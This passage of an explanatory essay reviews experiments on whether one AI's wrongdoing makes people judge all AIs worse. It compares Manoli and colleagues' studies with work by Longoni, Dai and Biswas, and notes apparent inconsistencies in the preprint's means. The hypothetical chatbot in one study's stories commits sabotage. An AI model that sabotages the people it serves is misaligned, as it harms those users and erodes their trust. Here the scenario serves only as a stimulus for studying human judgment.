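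Some of the preprint's numbers also conflict. According to the text, the chatbot's own bad agency rose more than the human assistant's in Study 1, but the means rose by 1.90 for the chatbot and 2.63 for the human, so the claim that people judged the individual chatbot more harshly looks wrong. Two of Study 1's means for good agency seem to be swapped, and switching them back gives similar falls of 0.55 for chatbots and 0.65 for human assistants. In Study 2, both means for AIs' good agency (4.95 and 4.73) are higher than their overall average of 4.71, which is impossible. The table's figures for bad agency don't have this problem.

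### Why one AI's misconduct might count against the rest

Manoli and colleagues tentatively explain the double standard by outgroup homogeneity, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. People know both good and bad humans, so one bad human assistant gives them little reason to think worse of humans in general. AIs may seem much alike to them, so they take one AI's bad behavior as strong evidence about the rest. The paper acknowledges that it did not test this mechanism, and the experiments didn't measure how alike participants thought AIs were.

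Any of the three design changes could explain why spillover to humans was so much weaker in Study 2 than in Study 1. "Humans" is a much broader category than "personal assistants", a name makes Ezal an individual, and rating humans beside AIs may have reminded people how varied humans are. The same changes applied to AIs but didn't stop the spillover to them, which is why Manoli and colleagues think people must also perceive AIs differently from humans. But they made all three changes at once, so the data can't show which mattered.

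They also mention the simpler possibility that people have little experience of AIs. Someone who has known thousands of humans and used two chatbots should revise their opinion of AIs a good deal because of one more AI, but barely revise their opinion of humanity because of one more human. If so, "double standard" is too harsh a name, because people would be applying the same standard to different amounts of evidence. It can even be reasonable to see AIs as alike, since many products run on the same few models.

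The best test of the homogeneity idea is about mistakes rather than wrongdoing. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about errors in government services. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, and the second group rated a person doing that job. The average ratings were 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. People with a background in technology showed a similar gap.

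Longoni and colleagues then measured how similar participants thought the members of each group were to one another. Algorithms scored 5.60 and people 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected errors. In a further study, they told some participants that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common. Expected errors for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the figure for a human. If the effect came from a general dislike of algorithms, this information should not have reduced it, so the result is good evidence that perceived similarity drives the effect.

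The experiment is weaker evidence for the "outgroup" part. Participants said they belonged to the same group as the human workers and not the algorithms, but the experiment changed only how varied the algorithms seemed. People might think algorithms are alike because software is easy to copy, not because they see algorithms as an outgroup.

The two projects seem to disagree about narrow groups. Longoni and colleagues found a gap between algorithms and people doing the same job, whereas Manoli and colleagues found no significant asymmetry between chatbot and human assistants. Part of the reason may be that Longoni's main government studies had no condition in which nothing went wrong, so they compared opinions after a failure without measuring how much the failure had changed them. If Manoli's studies were compared the same way, Study 1 would also show a gap, since chatbots scored 3.93 on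 bad agency after sabotage and human assistants 3.49. Study 2 would show the opposite of a double standard, with AIs at 3.61 and humans at 4.15. The neutral condition shows that AIs had started much lower.

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the broader pattern, though it doesn't repeat the moral experiment. In its four experiments, people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. The paper attributes this to a belief that AIs are inflexible and can't learn from their mistakes. This is a rival to the homogeneity explanation, but both could be true, since someone who thinks that no AI can learn also thinks that AIs are alike in that respect.

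Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied spillover within a single system. Their 240 participants used one simulated AI, whose accuracy differed by task, to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Each extra 10 points in someone's estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task went with a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher for the next. Within a task, people revised their estimates only about half as fast as the evidence justified. If moral opinions work the same way, which nobody has shown, a bad first impression of AI could last a long time. Manoli and colleagues took their measurements straight after the story and didn't follow up with participants later.

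They suggest that designers make the differences between AI systems clearer and have AIs apologise for their mistakes. The contractor study supports the first idea, at least for errors. If Dai and colleagues are right, evidence that an AI had learned from its mistake should also help. Longoni and colleagues also removed the gap by giving a human the final decision, but participants may have been trusting the human. If so, human oversight would protect confidence in the service without improving people's view of the AI.
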